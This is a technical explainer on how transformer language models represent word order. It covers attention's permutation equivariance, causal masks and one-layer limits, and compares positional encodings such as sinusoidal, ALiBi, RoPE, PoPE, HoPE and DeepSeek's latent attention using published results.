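# How transformers track word order, and what fails when attention depends on token identity alone

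## Why attention alone cannot see word order

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation. Recurrent networks, the standard tool at the time, read a text one word at a time and update a running summary, so word order automatically affects the result. A transformer takes in all the words at once. Its central operation, attention, compares words by their content, and the comparison has no term for word position.

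Word order therefore has to reach the model through a position encoding or a causal mask. A position encoding is any device that makes attention depend on the positions of words. A causal mask lets each word attend only to itself and earlier words. Without either, the model computes the same thing about each word in "dog bites man" as it does in "man bites dog".

### Tokens, vectors and attention

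A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary had about 50,000 entries in the small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

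Each transformer layer combines an attention layer with a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network applies the same weights to the vector at each position separately, so only attention can move information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, so it makes sense to study one head at a time.

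Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A head computes three vectors from it. The query $q_i = x_iW_Q$ encodes what the head should look for on behalf of this token, the key $k_i = x_iW_K$ is what the token offers for matching, and the value $v_i = x_iW_V$ is what the head passes on to any token that reads from this one. Matching the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ gives the attention score:

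$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions of the queries and keys. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with $d_k$ and the softmax would put almost all the weight on a single token. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

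With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this becomes the formula that Vaswani and colleagues gave:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The subscripts $i$ and $j$ are only labels. The formula doesn't use their numerical values, so a token two places back and a token two hundred places back receive the same score if their keys are the same.

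Models that generate text add a causal mask. In training they predict the next token at every position at once, and if a position could attend to later tokens, the model would copy the answer. The mask prevents this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ is greater than $i$. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get no weight.

### Attention as a lookup table

In the first layer of a model without position encodings, $x_i$ is just the embedding of the token at position $i$. The score between two positions therefore depends only on which two tokens are there, which makes this token-only attention. One could compute all the scores in advance and store them in a table with a row for every query token and a column for every key token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion cells, and training fixes their values, so they are the same for every sentence the trained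 model processes.

Elhage and colleagues read such tables directly out of trained one-layer models. They describe what a head does with its table as a set of skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, a gap of any length, the current token, and a next token that becomes more likely. For instance, a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". They also found a flaw that follows from this construction. The current token determines how strongly the head attends to "keep", but "keep" alone determines which next tokens become more likely as a result. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay".

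When attention depends on token identity alone, a query gives every copy of a token the same score. In "the dog saw the cat", the query from "cat" matches both copies of "the" equally well.

The table is no longer enough from the second layer on, because the residual stream at each position now includes the output of the first layer's heads. Whether that output can carry information about word order depends on the attention mask.

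### Without a mask, reordering the input only reorders the output

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors of a sentence, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, so that $PX$ has the same rows in another order. We claim that every layer $f$ satisfies $f(PX) = P f(X)$, a property called permutation equivariance.

The queries of the reordered sentence are $PXW_Q = PQ$, and in the same way its keys are $PK$ and its values $PV$. Its scores are

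$$S' = \frac{(PQ)(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} = P S P^\top$$

Rows and columns have both moved. The score of "bites" for "dog" is the same number as before in a different cell. The softmax works along each row, and shuffling the entries of a row merely shuffles the weights that come out, so the weight matrix $A$ becomes $PAP^\top$. A permutation matrix times its transpose is the identity, which gives

$$Y' = (PAP^\top)(PV) = PAV = PY$$

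That settles a single head. The outputs of several heads add up, and a sum of reordered matrices is the reordered sum. The feed-forward network treats every row alike, and so does normalisation, the rescaling of each vector that transformers also perform. The whole layer therefore maps $PX$ to a reordered copy of its usual output. That copy is the input to the next layer, where the argument applies again, and so on to the top. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) has the matrix proof for one attention layer, and Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the symmetry through all layers by induction. (Cirrincione's formula for the result attaches the permutation to the wrong side of the equation, which is harmless only for permutations that undo themselves, such as a swap.)

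When attention depends on token identity alone, feeding a layer a text backwards just reverses the order of its outputs. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that this happens even though the reversed text is probably gibberish. The vector for "dog" is the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" at every layer. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024) states the problem for next-token prediction, where a model that predicts from the last token's vector gives the same answer for every arrangement of the tokens before it.

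When attention depends on token identity alone, swapping the two copies of "the" in "the dog saw the cat" leaves the input unchanged. The outputs at those two positions must therefore be equal in every layer, and no later component can distinguish them. The number of copies still affects the result because each copy adds its own term to the softmax sum, so the input amounts to a bag of tokens with counts.

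Cirrincione concludes that a transformer without a positional signal cannot solve any task in which order matters. This holds for unmasked transformers, such as encoder models that read a finished text in both directions, but Cirrincione words the theorem as if it held for any transformer. The proof above fails with a mask because reordering the tokens does not reorder the mask, which blocks the cells above the diagonal whichever tokens are there. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) already contained a proof that masked self-attention is not permutation equivariant.

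### With a mask and one layer, the last token still sees a bag

A causal mask makes some of a model's outputs depend on word order, but not necessarily the output that gives the answer. In a single-layer model with a causal mask and no position encodings, the output at the last token depends only on that token and the collection of tokens before it, regardless of their order.

The reason is that the mask removes nothing from the last row. Token $n$ may attend to every token in the text, itself included. Let $c(w)$ be the number of times the token $w$ occurs in the text, $s(t_n, w)$ the table entry for the last token $t_n$ and $w$, and $v(w)$ the value vector of $w$. Then grouping equal terms gives

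$$y_n = \frac{\sum_w c(w)\,e^{s(t_n,\,w)}\,v(w)}{\sum_w c(w)\,e^{s(t_n,\,w)}}$$

Only counts appear on the right-hand side. The same holds for every other head in the layer. The feed-forward network then acts only on the vector at position $n$, so it cannot restore the order.

Take the two sentences "dog bites man ." and "man bites dog .", with the full stop as the last token, and suppose that a head's table gives the full stop these scores:

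| Key token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Place in "dog bites man ." | Place in "man bites dog ." |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 1 | 3 |
| bites | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2 | 2 |
| man | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 3 | 1 |
| . | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 4 | 4 |

The exponentials sum to 12.11 in both sentences, and dividing each one by that sum gives the weights. The head's output at the full stop is about 0.61 times the value of "dog", plus 0.08 times that of "bites", 0.22 times that of "man" and 0.08 times that of the full stop. Different scores would change the mixture in the same way for both sentences. If the next word had to name who was bitten, the model would give the same probabilities for both sentences.

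The mask does make the head's outputs differ earlier in the two sentences. At "bites", the head can read from "dog" in one sentence and from "man" in the other. Carrying that difference to the full stop takes a second layer, which is how deeper masked models recover order without position encodings. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, likewise distinguishes one-layer masked models, which need position encodings, from deeper ones, which do not.

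Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove in *Position Coupling* that if two prompts contain the same tokens in any order and end in the same token, a one-layer masked model without positional encodings predicts the same next token for both. An addition problem ends in an equals sign, so the model gives 653 + 49 and 356 + 49 the same first digit. After that digit is added to both prompts, they still contain the same tokens and end alike, so the remaining digits also match. They also calculate the largest share of problems that any such model could get entirely right: 6.2% for three-digit addition, 1% for four digits and 0.13% for five. More data or a better training method cannot raise these limits, and writing the answer in reverse does not help either.

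### Tools for finding where order is used

The proofs above apply to models without position information. Working language models have this information, and it takes experiments to find out which components use it. Interpretability researchers try to identify the circuit for a task, which is the subset of components and connections that carries it out. Rai, Zhou and colleagues describe the usual methods in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024).

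Activation patching uses two prompts with different answers, such as "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal activation with its value from the other, and measures how much the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with an average over many inputs. The average is usually safer, although it too can be a vector the model never produces in use. For example, if a component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle.

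Both methods usually measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". A component that raises both scores equally doesn't change this difference, but it would appear to contribute to the right answer if only the "Paris" score were measured.

A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict a property from another model's activations. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained a four-layer network to predict a token's position from its vector. They used the digits 5 to 9 for training and 0 to 4 for testing so that the probe could not succeed by memorising examples. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it, which researchers can investigate with patching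 and ablation.

### Three meanings of position

In such experiments, "position" can mean different quantities. In the seven tokens "Buy milk , brown bread and eggs", the absolute index of "eggs" is 7, counting from the start of the text. Its relative distance from "bread" is 2, and its ordinal place on the list is third. Adding "Please" at the front changes the index to 8 but leaves the distance and the ordinal place the same. Replacing "eggs" with "fresh eggs" increases the distance from "bread" to 3, but eggs are still the third item.

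Vaswani and colleagues had the first two in mind when they wrote that a transformer needs information about the "relative or absolute position" of its tokens. They added a vector for each token's absolute index to its embedding, hoping the model could easily derive distances from it. Trained models do learn to use distance. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models, which had position encodings, that mainly follow relative position, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

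Addition depends on each digit's ordinal place within its number, because the tens digit of one number is added to the tens digit of the other, wherever they stand in the text. Cho and colleagues built this into the encoding. In 653 + 049, they give the digits 6, 5 and 3 the position numbers 6, 7 and 8, and give the digits 0, 4 and 9 the same three numbers, with the starting number drawn at random during training. This is technically an absolute encoding with repeated numbers, but it marks each digit's place within its own number. Their one-layer models, trained this way on sums of up to 30 digits, got more than 95% of 200-digit sums exactly right in the median run.

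## How encodings put position into the attention score

An encoding can make the attention score $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ depend on positions $i$ and $j$ by adding a position vector to each token's vector before the head computes queries and keys, adding a number to the finished score, or rotating the queries and keys. Position vectors mark a token's absolute index. Rotations and added numbers make the score depend on relative distance, $i-j$, which is never negative under a causal mask.

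### Adding a vector to each token

In the original transformer, the first layer receives $x_i = e_i + p_i$, the token's embedding plus the vector for its index. Leaving normalisation aside, and writing $M$ for $W_QW_K^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, the score expands into four terms:

$$s_{ij} = (e_i+p_i)\,M\,(e_j+p_j)^\top = e_iMe_j^\top + e_iMp_j^\top + p_iMe_j^\top + p_iMp_j^\top$$

| Term | What it matches | Example of what a head can do with it |
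|---|---|---|
| $e_iMe_j^\top$ | query token with key token | attend from "in" to "keep", as in token-only attention |
| $e_iMp_j^\top$ | query token with key index | attend from a full stop to the first place in the text, whatever is there |
| $p_iMe_j^\top$ | query index with key token | look for names from the tenth place in the text but not from the second |
| $p_iMp_j^\top$ | query index with key index | attend from every token to the one before it |

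In "the dog saw the cat", both copies of "the" have the same embedding $e_j$. For a given query, the terms $e_iMe_j^\top$ and $p_iMe_j^\top$ therefore add the same amount to each copy's score, so a first-layer head can tell the copies apart only through the terms that contain $p_j$.

All four terms use the same matrix $M$. Its rank is at most $d_k$, which is 64 in the original transformer, so a head that matches tokens in fine detail has fewer directions left for matching positions. The position vector also enters the value, $v_j = (e_j+p_j)W_V$, so a head can pass on the index of the token it read from. The expansion is exact only in the first layer, because later layers receive vectors in which earlier heads and feed-forward networks have mixed tokens and positions.

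Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sines and cosines. Each frequency $\omega$ contributes the two numbers $\cos i\omega$ and $\sin i\omega$, and the frequencies run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Moving $k$ tokens along the text rotates this pair of numbers by the angle $k\omega$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos (i+k)\omega\\ \sin (i+k)\omega\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos k\omega & -\sin k\omega\\ \sin k\omega & \cos k\omega\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos i\omega\\ \sin i\omega\end{pmatrix}$$

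The matrix depends on $k$ but not on $i$, so the same linear map takes every position vector to the one $k$ places later. A head can learn such a map as part of $M$. If $M$ compensates for one step of rotation, the term $p_iMp_j^\top$ becomes a sum of cosines $\cos((i-j-1)\omega)$. This sum is largest at $j = i-1$, so the head favours the previous token at every position in the text.

Other models, including GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each index and store the vectors in a table. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a table has no vector for an index not reached in training, which fixes the maximum length of the text. The architecture also doesn't relate one row of the table to the next, so the model has to learn from data that index 8 comes after index 7.

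### Adding a distance bias to the score

The language model T5 uses no position vectors. It adds a number to the score after the query has met the key. If $s^0_{ij}$ is the score from content alone, then

$$s_{ij} = s^0_{ij} + b(i-j)$$

In T5, the bias is $b(i-j) = r_{\beta(i-j)}$. The function $\beta$ sorts distances into buckets, and $r$ is a learned number for each bucket. The buckets get wider as the distance grows, and all distances beyond a threshold share the last bucket. A distance that never occurred in training therefore still has a bias.

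ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", uses a straight line:

$$b(i-j) = -\lambda\,(i-j)$$

The slope $\lambda$ is a positive constant that differs between heads and stays fixed during training. Every extra token of distance lowers the score by the same amount, which biases the head toward recent tokens. The open model BLOOM used this encoding.

Adding a bias leaves the content match as it was, because the softmax turns the sum into a product:

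$$e^{s^0_{ij}+b(i-j)} = e^{s^0_{ij}}\cdot e^{b(i-j)}$$

Before normalisation, each weight is a content factor times a distance factor. In "the dog saw the cat", the two copies of "the" are 4 and 1 positions before "cat". With a slope of 0.5, their distance factors for the query from "cat" are $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so the nearer copy gets about 4.5 times the weight of the farther one.

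The distance factor is the same for all tokens. Suppose a head's query matches "dog" better than "man" by one point. If "dog" is five tokens back in one text and "man" is five tokens back in another, their scores differ by one point, as they would if both were 500 tokens back. The drawback is that each head has only one distance preference. To find verbs nearby and names far away, a model needs either separate heads or content scores large enough to overcome the bias.

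### Rotating queries and keys

Most open models now use rotary encoding, or RoPE, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as examples. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls RoPE the standard choice for modern language models, and *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (Lévy, Videau and colleagues, 2026) still described it as the default in September 2026. Their example models date from 2025 or earlier, so for the newest releases the claim rests on these general descriptions, not on a count of models.

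A head with rotary encoding splits each query and key into $d_k/2$ pairs of coordinates. Each pair is a vector in a plane. Pair $m$ has a frequency $\theta_m$, in radians per token. The encoding rotates pair $m$ by $i\theta_m$ in a query at index $i$ and by $j\theta_m$ in a key at index $j$.

Let $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ be the angles of the two arrows before the encoding turns them. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and this angle is now

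$$(\phi_q + i\theta_m) - (\phi_k + j\theta_m) = (\phi_q - \phi_k) + (i-j)\,\theta_m$$

Adding up the pairs gives the rotary score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m} |q_i^{(m)}|\,|k_j^{(m)}|\,\cos\!\big(\phi_q^{(m)} - \phi_k^{(m)} + (i-j)\,\theta_m\big)$$

The encoding rotates each query and key vector by an angle set by its absolute index, but the score depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. The vectors' lengths and the content phase $\phi_q - \phi_k$ come from the tokens themselves. The encoding does not rotate the value vectors, so it affects which tokens a head attends to but adds no position information to what the head copies from them.

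The table shows how much a single pair contributes to the score, before division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, when the pair turns by 0.8 radians per token and both arrows have length 1. In one case the two arrows start at the same angle, and in the other the key starts 0.8 radians ahead of the query.

| Distance | Same starting angle | Key 0.8 radians ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
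| 2 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| 3 | −0.74 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.74 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

When the query and key start at the same angle, the contribution is largest at distance 0, where a token attends to itself. If the key starts 0.8 radians ahead, one step of rotation cancels the gap and the peak moves to distance 1. A head can learn to favour the previous token this way.

A single pair can't reliably distinguish distances, as the row for distance 8 shows. The pair completes a full turn every 7.9 tokens, so a key eight tokens back scores almost as high as one at distance 0. Heads avoid this problem by combining many frequencies, whose cosines all reach their maximum together only at the preferred distance. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) examines the plain sum $\sum_m \cos(n\theta_m)$, in which all arrows have the same length and there are no gaps. Among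 whole-number distances $n$, the sum has a single maximum at 0, but its highest value at four or more tokens is 0.67 to 0.79 of that maximum, depending on the choice of frequencies. The softmax widens this difference. If the peak score is 10, a key that scores 7.9 receives about an eighth of the peak's weight.

### Fast and slow frequencies

The standard frequencies form a geometric sequence, $\theta_m = b^{-2m/d_k}$, where $m$ runs from 0 to $d_k/2 - 1$ and the base $b$ is usually 10,000. In a head with 64 dimensions, the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token and completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest pair takes about 47,000 tokens.

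A fast pair distinguishes one distance from the next, while a slow pair matches content almost regardless of distance. Over 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only 0.27 radians, which reduces the contribution of two initially aligned arrows by less than 4%.

Lévy and colleagues call a pair slow if it does not complete a turn within the training length. Slow pairs cause trouble in longer texts because they reach angles the model has never learned to handle, while fast pairs have already gone through every angle during training. In heads with 128 dimensions and a training length of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 pairs are slow at a base of 10,000. Raising the base to 500,000, a common adjustment for long texts, increases the number to 32.

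They measured the damage with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Within the training length, their models with 1 billion parameters had perplexities of 17.2 to 17.5 on books, whichever encoding they used. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, perplexity rose above 450 for the rotary model with the larger base and was even higher for the one with the standard base.

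Kazemnejad and colleagues saw rotary encoding fail on much shorter inputs. They trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. Most tasks used training examples of length up to 20 and test examples of length up to 40. Nearly all the models solved the tasks at the training lengths. At greater lengths, T5's bias was the best of the four encodings, ALiBi was in the middle, and sinusoidal vectors and rotary encoding did badly. Rotary scores depend only on relative distance, but the rotary models behaved more like those with absolute vectors. Unseen angles would explain this, though the experiment did not test it. Kazemnejad and colleagues also cite a measurement in which T5's bias made training and inference almost twice as slow as absolute vectors did.

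### Why rotation ties content to distance

The rotary formula puts the content phase and the distance inside the same cosine, so a token affects both how strongly a key matches and the distance at which it matches best.

The two columns of the worked example can stand for two tokens, A and B. Token A's key starts at the same angle as the query, and token B's key starts 0.8 radians ahead. At distance 0, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.70, so the query attends more to A. At distance 2, A scores −0.03 and B still scores 0.70, so the query attends more to B. The change in distance alone reversed the ranking, and an added bias could never reverse it in this way.

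Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe this as an entanglement of "what" and "where". They expect it to cause problems when a head should match on only one of the two, either finding a particular token at any distance or reading whichever token is at a particular distance. Rotary encoding still allows both. A head can match on content using slow pairs, which hardly rotate. To match on position alone, it can give all tokens nearly the same key angle in its fast pairs, so that the content phase is almost constant. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such solutions easily.

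### A polar encoding without the content phase

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose an encoding called PoPE (polar coordinate position embedding) that removes the content phase. It does not combine coordinates into pairs. Each of the $d_k$ coordinates of the query and the key becomes the length of its own arrow, and the angle depends only on position. With the same distance $i-j$ as before, and leaving out the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

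$$s_{ij} = \sum_{c=1}^{d_k} \sigma(q_{i,c})\,\sigma(k_{j,c})\,\cos\!\big((i-j)\,\theta_c - \delta_c\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$$

The softplus function $\sigma$ makes every length positive. The learned shift $\delta_c$ lets a head attend most strongly at a distance other than zero, as the phase gap does in rotary encoding, but $\delta_c$ does not depend on the tokens. PoPE has twice as many frequencies as rotary encoding because each coordinate has its own.

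The separation is less complete than with an added bias. The tokens still determine the lengths, which set how much each frequency counts, so the tokens affect how the score changes with distance. If all the shifts are zero, however, every cosine peaks at distance 0, so the sum also peaks there whatever the tokens are, which rotary encoding does not guarantee.

To test the idea, they designed a task called Indirect Indexing. The model is given a string of 20 to 40 different letters, followed by one letter from the string and a shift between −15 and +15. It must name the letter that many places away, counting left for negative shifts and right for positive ones. If the string contains "VNlCzX", the query "z, −3" has the answer "N". The model must find "z" by content and then use only distance to find the answer. They trained three eight-layer models for each encoding, each on a million examples.

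| Encoding | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8% |
| Rotary on half the coordinates | 28.5% |
| ALiBi on half the heads | 27.4% |
| Rotary | 11.2% |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1% |
| Sinusoidal position vectors | 1.9% |

The alphabet has 52 letters, counting capitals, so a random guess is right 1.9% of the time. The sinusoidal models had learned nothing useful. Rotating only half the coordinates more than doubled the accuracy of rotary encoding, which fits the diagnosis, since the unrotated half can match content at any distance. The gap between PoPE and the other encodings is very large, but it reflects what the models learned from a million examples and does not prove that a rotary model cannot represent a solution.

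The differences were much smaller on ordinary text. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on web pages and found that PoPE lowered perplexity at every size, by 1.0% at 124 million parameters and 2.5% at 774 million. PoPE also had higher average accuracy on six standard language tests at every size, although at 253 million parameters it led by only 48.78% to 48.76%.

One of their controls makes it less certain that the separation causes the gain. They replaced softplus with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This version also has no content phase and no negative lengths, so it should have kept most of the gain if removing the content phase were enough. But its perplexity in the smallest model was 21.55, the same as with rotary encoding, and in the next size up it was 18.90, compared with 18.88 for rotary encoding. Softplus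 may simply be easier to train, since ReLU passes back no learning signal for coordinates it has set to zero.

Lévy and colleagues ran an independent comparison on other training texts, and the result went the other way.

| Study | Parameters | Rotary perplexity | PoPE perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | 124 million | 21.55 | 21.33 |
| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 |
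| Gopalakrishnan and colleagues | 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 |
| Lévy and colleagues | 124 million | 18.95 | 19.22 |
| Lévy and colleagues | 350 million | 15.16 | 15.28 |
| Lévy and colleagues | 1 billion | 17.70 | 17.81 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the training texts differ. Both groups were promoting their own encoding, so neither is neutral. But Lévy and colleagues reported that their encoding did no better than rotary on this measure either. On text of the usual length, the choice of encoding seems to matter little, as long as the model has one.

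The two groups agree more closely about long texts. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained on 1,024 tokens and tested on up to 10,240, and PoPE's perplexity stayed far more stable than rotary encoding's. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Lévy and colleagues, PoPE's perplexity between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens was 42.9, compared with more than 450 for rotary encoding. PoPE's perplexity was still more than twice its value within the training length.

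PoPE also had the lowest loss of six encodings on human genome data in the independent comparison. It had already beaten rotary encoding on such data in the original study. But it is slower than rotary encoding. Lévy and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model processed 43,400 tokens per second with PoPE and 61,700 with rotary encoding.

### Rotating only some of the coordinates

A simpler way to give heads a content match that ignores distance is to leave some pairs unrotated. If $R$ is the set of pairs that still turn, the score becomes

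$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_{m \in R} |q_i^{(m)}|\,|k_j^{(m)}|\cos\!\big(\phi_q^{(m)}-\phi_k^{(m)}+(i-j)\theta_m\big) + \sum_{m \notin R} q_i^{(m)}\cdot k_j^{(m)}\Big)$$

The second sum contains no distance term. In the first layer, it depends only on token identity, like the score described at the start, and the rotated pairs supply the position.

The slowest pairs carry little information about distance, so they are the natural ones to leave unrotated. Karypis and colleagues tested a version of this idea, called partial RoPE, in models from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated, or 8 of the 32 in each attention head. The gains were tiny. Perplexity fell from 18.238 to 18.227 in the model with 217 million parameters and rose slightly in the smallest model.

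In a follow-up experiment, the models learned their rotation frequencies during training, which added 32 parameters to the whole model. The slowest frequencies moved close to zero in all the models, so training effectively removed much the same rotations that partial RoPE removes by hand. One of the remaining pairs completes a turn in about 2.2 times the training length. With no phase gap, its cosine falls steadily from 1 at distance 0 to −0.96 at the far end of the training window, which is close to an ALiBi penalty. At the largest size, models with the standard frequencies needed 3.4% more computation to match the models with learned frequencies.

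A model can work well with only a small share of its coordinates rotated. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports results on two versions of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On one version, one set of models had a perplexity of 23.0 with all coordinates rotated, 23.3 with 10% and 27.7 with 4%. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. On the other version, however, the same models had a perplexity of 57.8 with full rotation and 64.5 with 10%.

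An encoding called HoPE leaves all the slow pairs unrotated, so none of them can reach an unfamiliar angle. In the 1-billion-parameter models of Lévy and colleagues, half of all pairs were slow, and leaving them unrotated barely changed perplexity within the training length (17.68, compared with 17.67 for rotary encoding with the same base). Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, HoPE's perplexity stayed near 19.

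A model can still retrieve distant information poorly even if some of its coordinates are unaffected by distance. Lévy and colleagues gave each model a topic with a codeword, then up to 2,048 unrelated tokens, then a wrong codeword, and finally asked for the original topic's codeword. For the longest digression, they measured at the last layer whether the model favoured the right codeword over the more recent wrong one. With a base of 500,000, rotary encoding favoured the right codeword on 78% of prompts and HoPE on only 17%. With a base of 10,000, PoPE reached 51% and rotary encoding 22%. At an equal base, removing the content phase, as PoPE does, therefore helped, while removing the slow rotations, as HoPE does, hurt. Raising the base of rotary encoding from 10,000 to 500,000 helped more than switching to PoPE.

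The highest figure, 86%, belonged to their own encoding, DaRoPE, which mixes content and position on purpose. Its fast pairs turn as usual. For the slow pairs, the head replaces the token's index with a number between 0 and the training length, which it computes mainly from the token's vector:

$$c(x_i) = L\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w\cdot x_i + \alpha\,\beta_i\big)$$

Here $L$ is the training length, $w$ and $\alpha$ are learned, and $\beta_i$ is the token's real index on a suitable scale. The sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1. Tokens with related content can receive similar numbers, and they then count as neighbours in the slow pairs however far apart they are in the text. Shuffling these numbers among the tokens removed most of the advantage, so the model was using them. If others replicate the result, mixing content with position is not harmful in itself, and the problem may be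 the way ordinary rotation mixes them.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek's models rotate only part of each key for a different reason, which is to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For long texts this store becomes very large. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model and kept in V3, first compresses each token's vector into a short one and computes the keys and values of all heads from that:

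$$c_j = \mathrm{norm}(x_jW_D), \qquad k_j^{\text{content}} = c_jW_{UK}, \qquad v_j = c_jW_{UV}$$

The model only has to store $c_j$, because it never needs to rebuild the content keys. Regrouping the product shows why:

$$q_i\,(c_jW_{UK})^\top = (q_iW_{UK}^\top)\,c_j^\top$$

The model multiplies the query by $W_{UK}^\top$ once and compares the result directly with every stored vector. Rotary encoding would put a rotation by $(i-j)\theta_m$ between $q_i$ and $W_{UK}^\top$. That rotation is different for every key, so the model could no longer use a single multiplication for all of them.

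DeepSeek's solution was to leave the content keys unrotated and add a small rotated part to each key, computed directly from $x_j$ without the compression:

$$k_j = \big[\,c_jW_{UK}\,;\ \mathrm{rotate}_j(x_jW_{KR})\,\big]$$

The query is split into unrotated and rotated parts to match the key, and the score is the sum of the two parts' dot products. The formula resembles that of partial RoPE, but here the key's unrotated part and the value must be computed from the compressed vector, while the key's rotated part bypasses it.

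Trained models don't have to send content through one path and position through the other. From the second layer on, $x_j$ can contain positional information from earlier heads, and some of it could pass into $c_j$. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) investigated whether content and position stay separate in a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters and 48 unrotated and 16 rotated dimensions per head. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then on simple children's stories, and used similar stories for the analysis.

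At layer 12, a linear probe trained on the compressed vector correctly identified whether a token referred to a character in the story 95.5% of the time, the same accuracy as a probe trained on the full residual stream. To test for absolute index, probes predicted which of 16 equal stretches of the text a token came from. They were right 21.7% of the time from the compressed vector and 37.2% of the time from the residual stream.

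The probe recovered position from the compressed vector with 21.7% accuracy, more than three times the 6.25% expected by chance. S and colleagues call this close to chance and conclude that the vector keeps content and discards position. A safer conclusion is that compression loses much of the information about position and almost none about characters. It also loses some information about the token's identity, for which accuracy fell from 96.5% to 73.4%. A linear probe can miss information that the vector holds in a more complicated form.

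For evidence about what the model uses, they added noise to the embeddings of three early tokens. At each layer, they multiplied the change in the compressed vector by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 had the highest score. As they acknowledge, this evidence is correlational. It shows which compressed vectors change when the prediction gets worse, but they did not restore the original vectors to see whether the prediction recovered, as in activation patching. The study also covers only one training run of one small model and has no ordinary transformer trained on the same data for comparison.

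The study also doesn't examine the rotated path. The 16 rotated dimensions come from $x_j$, which carries content, and their score has the same content phase as any other rotary score. Content and distance could therefore still mix in the rotated part even if the compressed vector held no information about position. Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Tucker Attention*, argue that latent attention doesn't need this part. They say a modified rotary encoding works directly with the compressed keys, which would simplify the design but also remove the separate path for position.

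## Order information from the causal mask alone

A model with a causal mask and at least two layers can use word order without any position encoding. The mask makes each position attend to a different number of tokens, and later layers can detect the difference. That number most directly indicates a token's absolute position, and the model has to work out distances from it.

### How a second layer recovers order

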